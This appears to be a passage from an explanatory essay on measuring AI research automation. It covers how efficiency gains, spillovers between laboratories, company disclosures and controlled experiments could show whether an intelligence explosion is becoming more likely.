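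It also helps to know where each gain came from, because some sources can run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If a company's kernels use 50% of the chip's capacity, improving them can at most double efficiency. A company that quickly doubled its efficiency three times, largely by having AI rewrite kernels, would have little reason to expect three more doublings from the same source.

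Discoveries made elsewhere can make one company's research look easier than it is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models improvements that spread between laboratories. Suppose that each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to another 0.7 units at that company and 0.4 units at the other. Neither company could sustain its progress alone, but together they generate 1.1 units for every one. If they stopped sharing ideas, progress at both would begin to fade, even though the problems had not become harder. Comparing a company's progress with the effort of the whole industry would reduce this error.

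### What laboratories would need to publish

Outsiders can't correct for most of these errors without figures that only AI companies have. Tadepalli estimates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together. Efficiency is therefore the most valuable single thing to measure, but detecting a change in β would also require a matching record of effort.

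Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the computing power behind each model trained since 2024, and how much they spend on staff, experiments and AI labour. The computing power used in final training runs is a poor substitute for these figures. They cite an estimate that such runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, while the rest went on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model.

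Total spending would also work as a measure of research effort if companies published a price index for their research inputs. A company that doubles its spending while its inputs become 20% cheaper has increased its effort 2.5-fold. No existing index fits, because computing gets cheaper while researchers' pay does not.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a longer list of measurements in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They think companies could track some of these relatively easily, including the number of researchers, the division of computing between uses, and the share of research spending that goes on capital instead of labour. Recording how researchers spend their time takes more work. For sensitive figures, they suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Such totals would suit estimates of β quite well, since ideas spread between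 companies, but they could hide a pause or a one-off jump at a single company.

Voluntary reporting has been patchy. METR notes that laboratories released a lot of useful data in the six months before September 2026 but could release much more. Chan and colleagues, who assessed the risk of an intelligence explosion, want governments to consider making standard reports compulsory. They say current rules either don't adequately cover AI used inside companies or don't specify what to report. Their list of things to report includes the pace of efficiency improvements and the fraction of research contributions that AI produces.

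With all these figures, a forecaster could tell whether the balance between effort and difficulty had shifted, but not why, because a company's designers and the systems they work on improve together. If each dollar spent on AI labour brings less progress than before, the remaining problems may be harder, or the newest AI may be a less useful researcher than its price suggests. Experiments can vary the designer and the system separately to help distinguish these explanations.

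### Experiments that could separate difficulty from ability

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments on three questions. The first is how much software progress came from better data, which researchers could measure by training models while changing only the data or only the algorithm. Ho and Whitfill would think a software intelligence explosion less likely if data explained most of the gains. The second is to what extent computing power limits research. A company could test this by randomly assigning computing budgets to its researchers and comparing the improvements they find. The third is whether small experiments reliably predict results at larger scales, which researchers could check by testing the same algorithms at increasing scale. These tests get very expensive near the size of the largest models, so only a few organisations could run them there.

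The results would improve forecasts, but none of these experiments measures β directly. Randomly assigned computing budgets show how much progress depends on computing power when difficulty and researchers' ability are the same. Tests at increasing scale show whether small gains survive, but the share that survives affects β only if it changes as systems improve.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions of the budget experiment. A company could run it with AI agents instead of people, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Suppose the answers are 15%, 45% and 70%. Doubling both raises the pace by a factor of 1.7, so λ is log₂(1.7), or about 0.77. The two inputs act almost independently, since 1.15 × 1.45 is about 1.67, close to 1.7. If managers instead expected 5% from doubling either input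 alone but 70% from doubling both, extra AI labour would be nearly useless without extra computers. Managers' guesses are weak evidence, but even rough answers would help estimate λ, which forecasters now set largely by assumption.

Cunningham and colleagues would like to measure γ with a randomised trial of how much extra AI capability adds to productivity. Researchers could work on similar, equally hard problems with AI systems of different ability, so differences between the groups would come from the AI. The trial would measure γ at one level of difficulty and would not measure β.

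Measuring β requires the reverse, a designer that stays the same while the technology advances. People can't provide this, because they learn from each advance. A company can keep an old AI model unchanged, however, and give it the same budget to improve successive versions of one program. Doing this with two or more models shows both effects, as in this invented example:

| Designer | Improvement to an early version | Improvement to a version twice as efficient |
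|---|---|---|
| Older AI model | 20% | 10% |
| Newer AI model | 40% | 30% |

For the older model, doubling the program's efficiency halves the improvement, so β is about 1. For the newer one, the improvement drops only from 40% to 30%, so β is about 0.4. The newer model's improvement is twice the older one's on the early version of the program and three times the older one's on the later version. The effect of difficulty would then depend on the designer's ability, and a β measured with one designer would be wrong for a better one. If the improvement halved for both models, forecasters would have more reason to apply one designer's β to the next.

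The nanoGPT speedrun could supply the versions. Its records span about five doublings of efficiency, and its training runs are small enough to repeat many times. But a model trained after contestants published their improvements may remember them. It would then do unusually well on the early versions and less well on the latest, where it had no published answers, so its β would look too high. AI companies could avoid this by using the private history of their own training code, if they kept it out of the models' training data. To learn about β above human level, they would also need designers that outperform the best people at improving that code.
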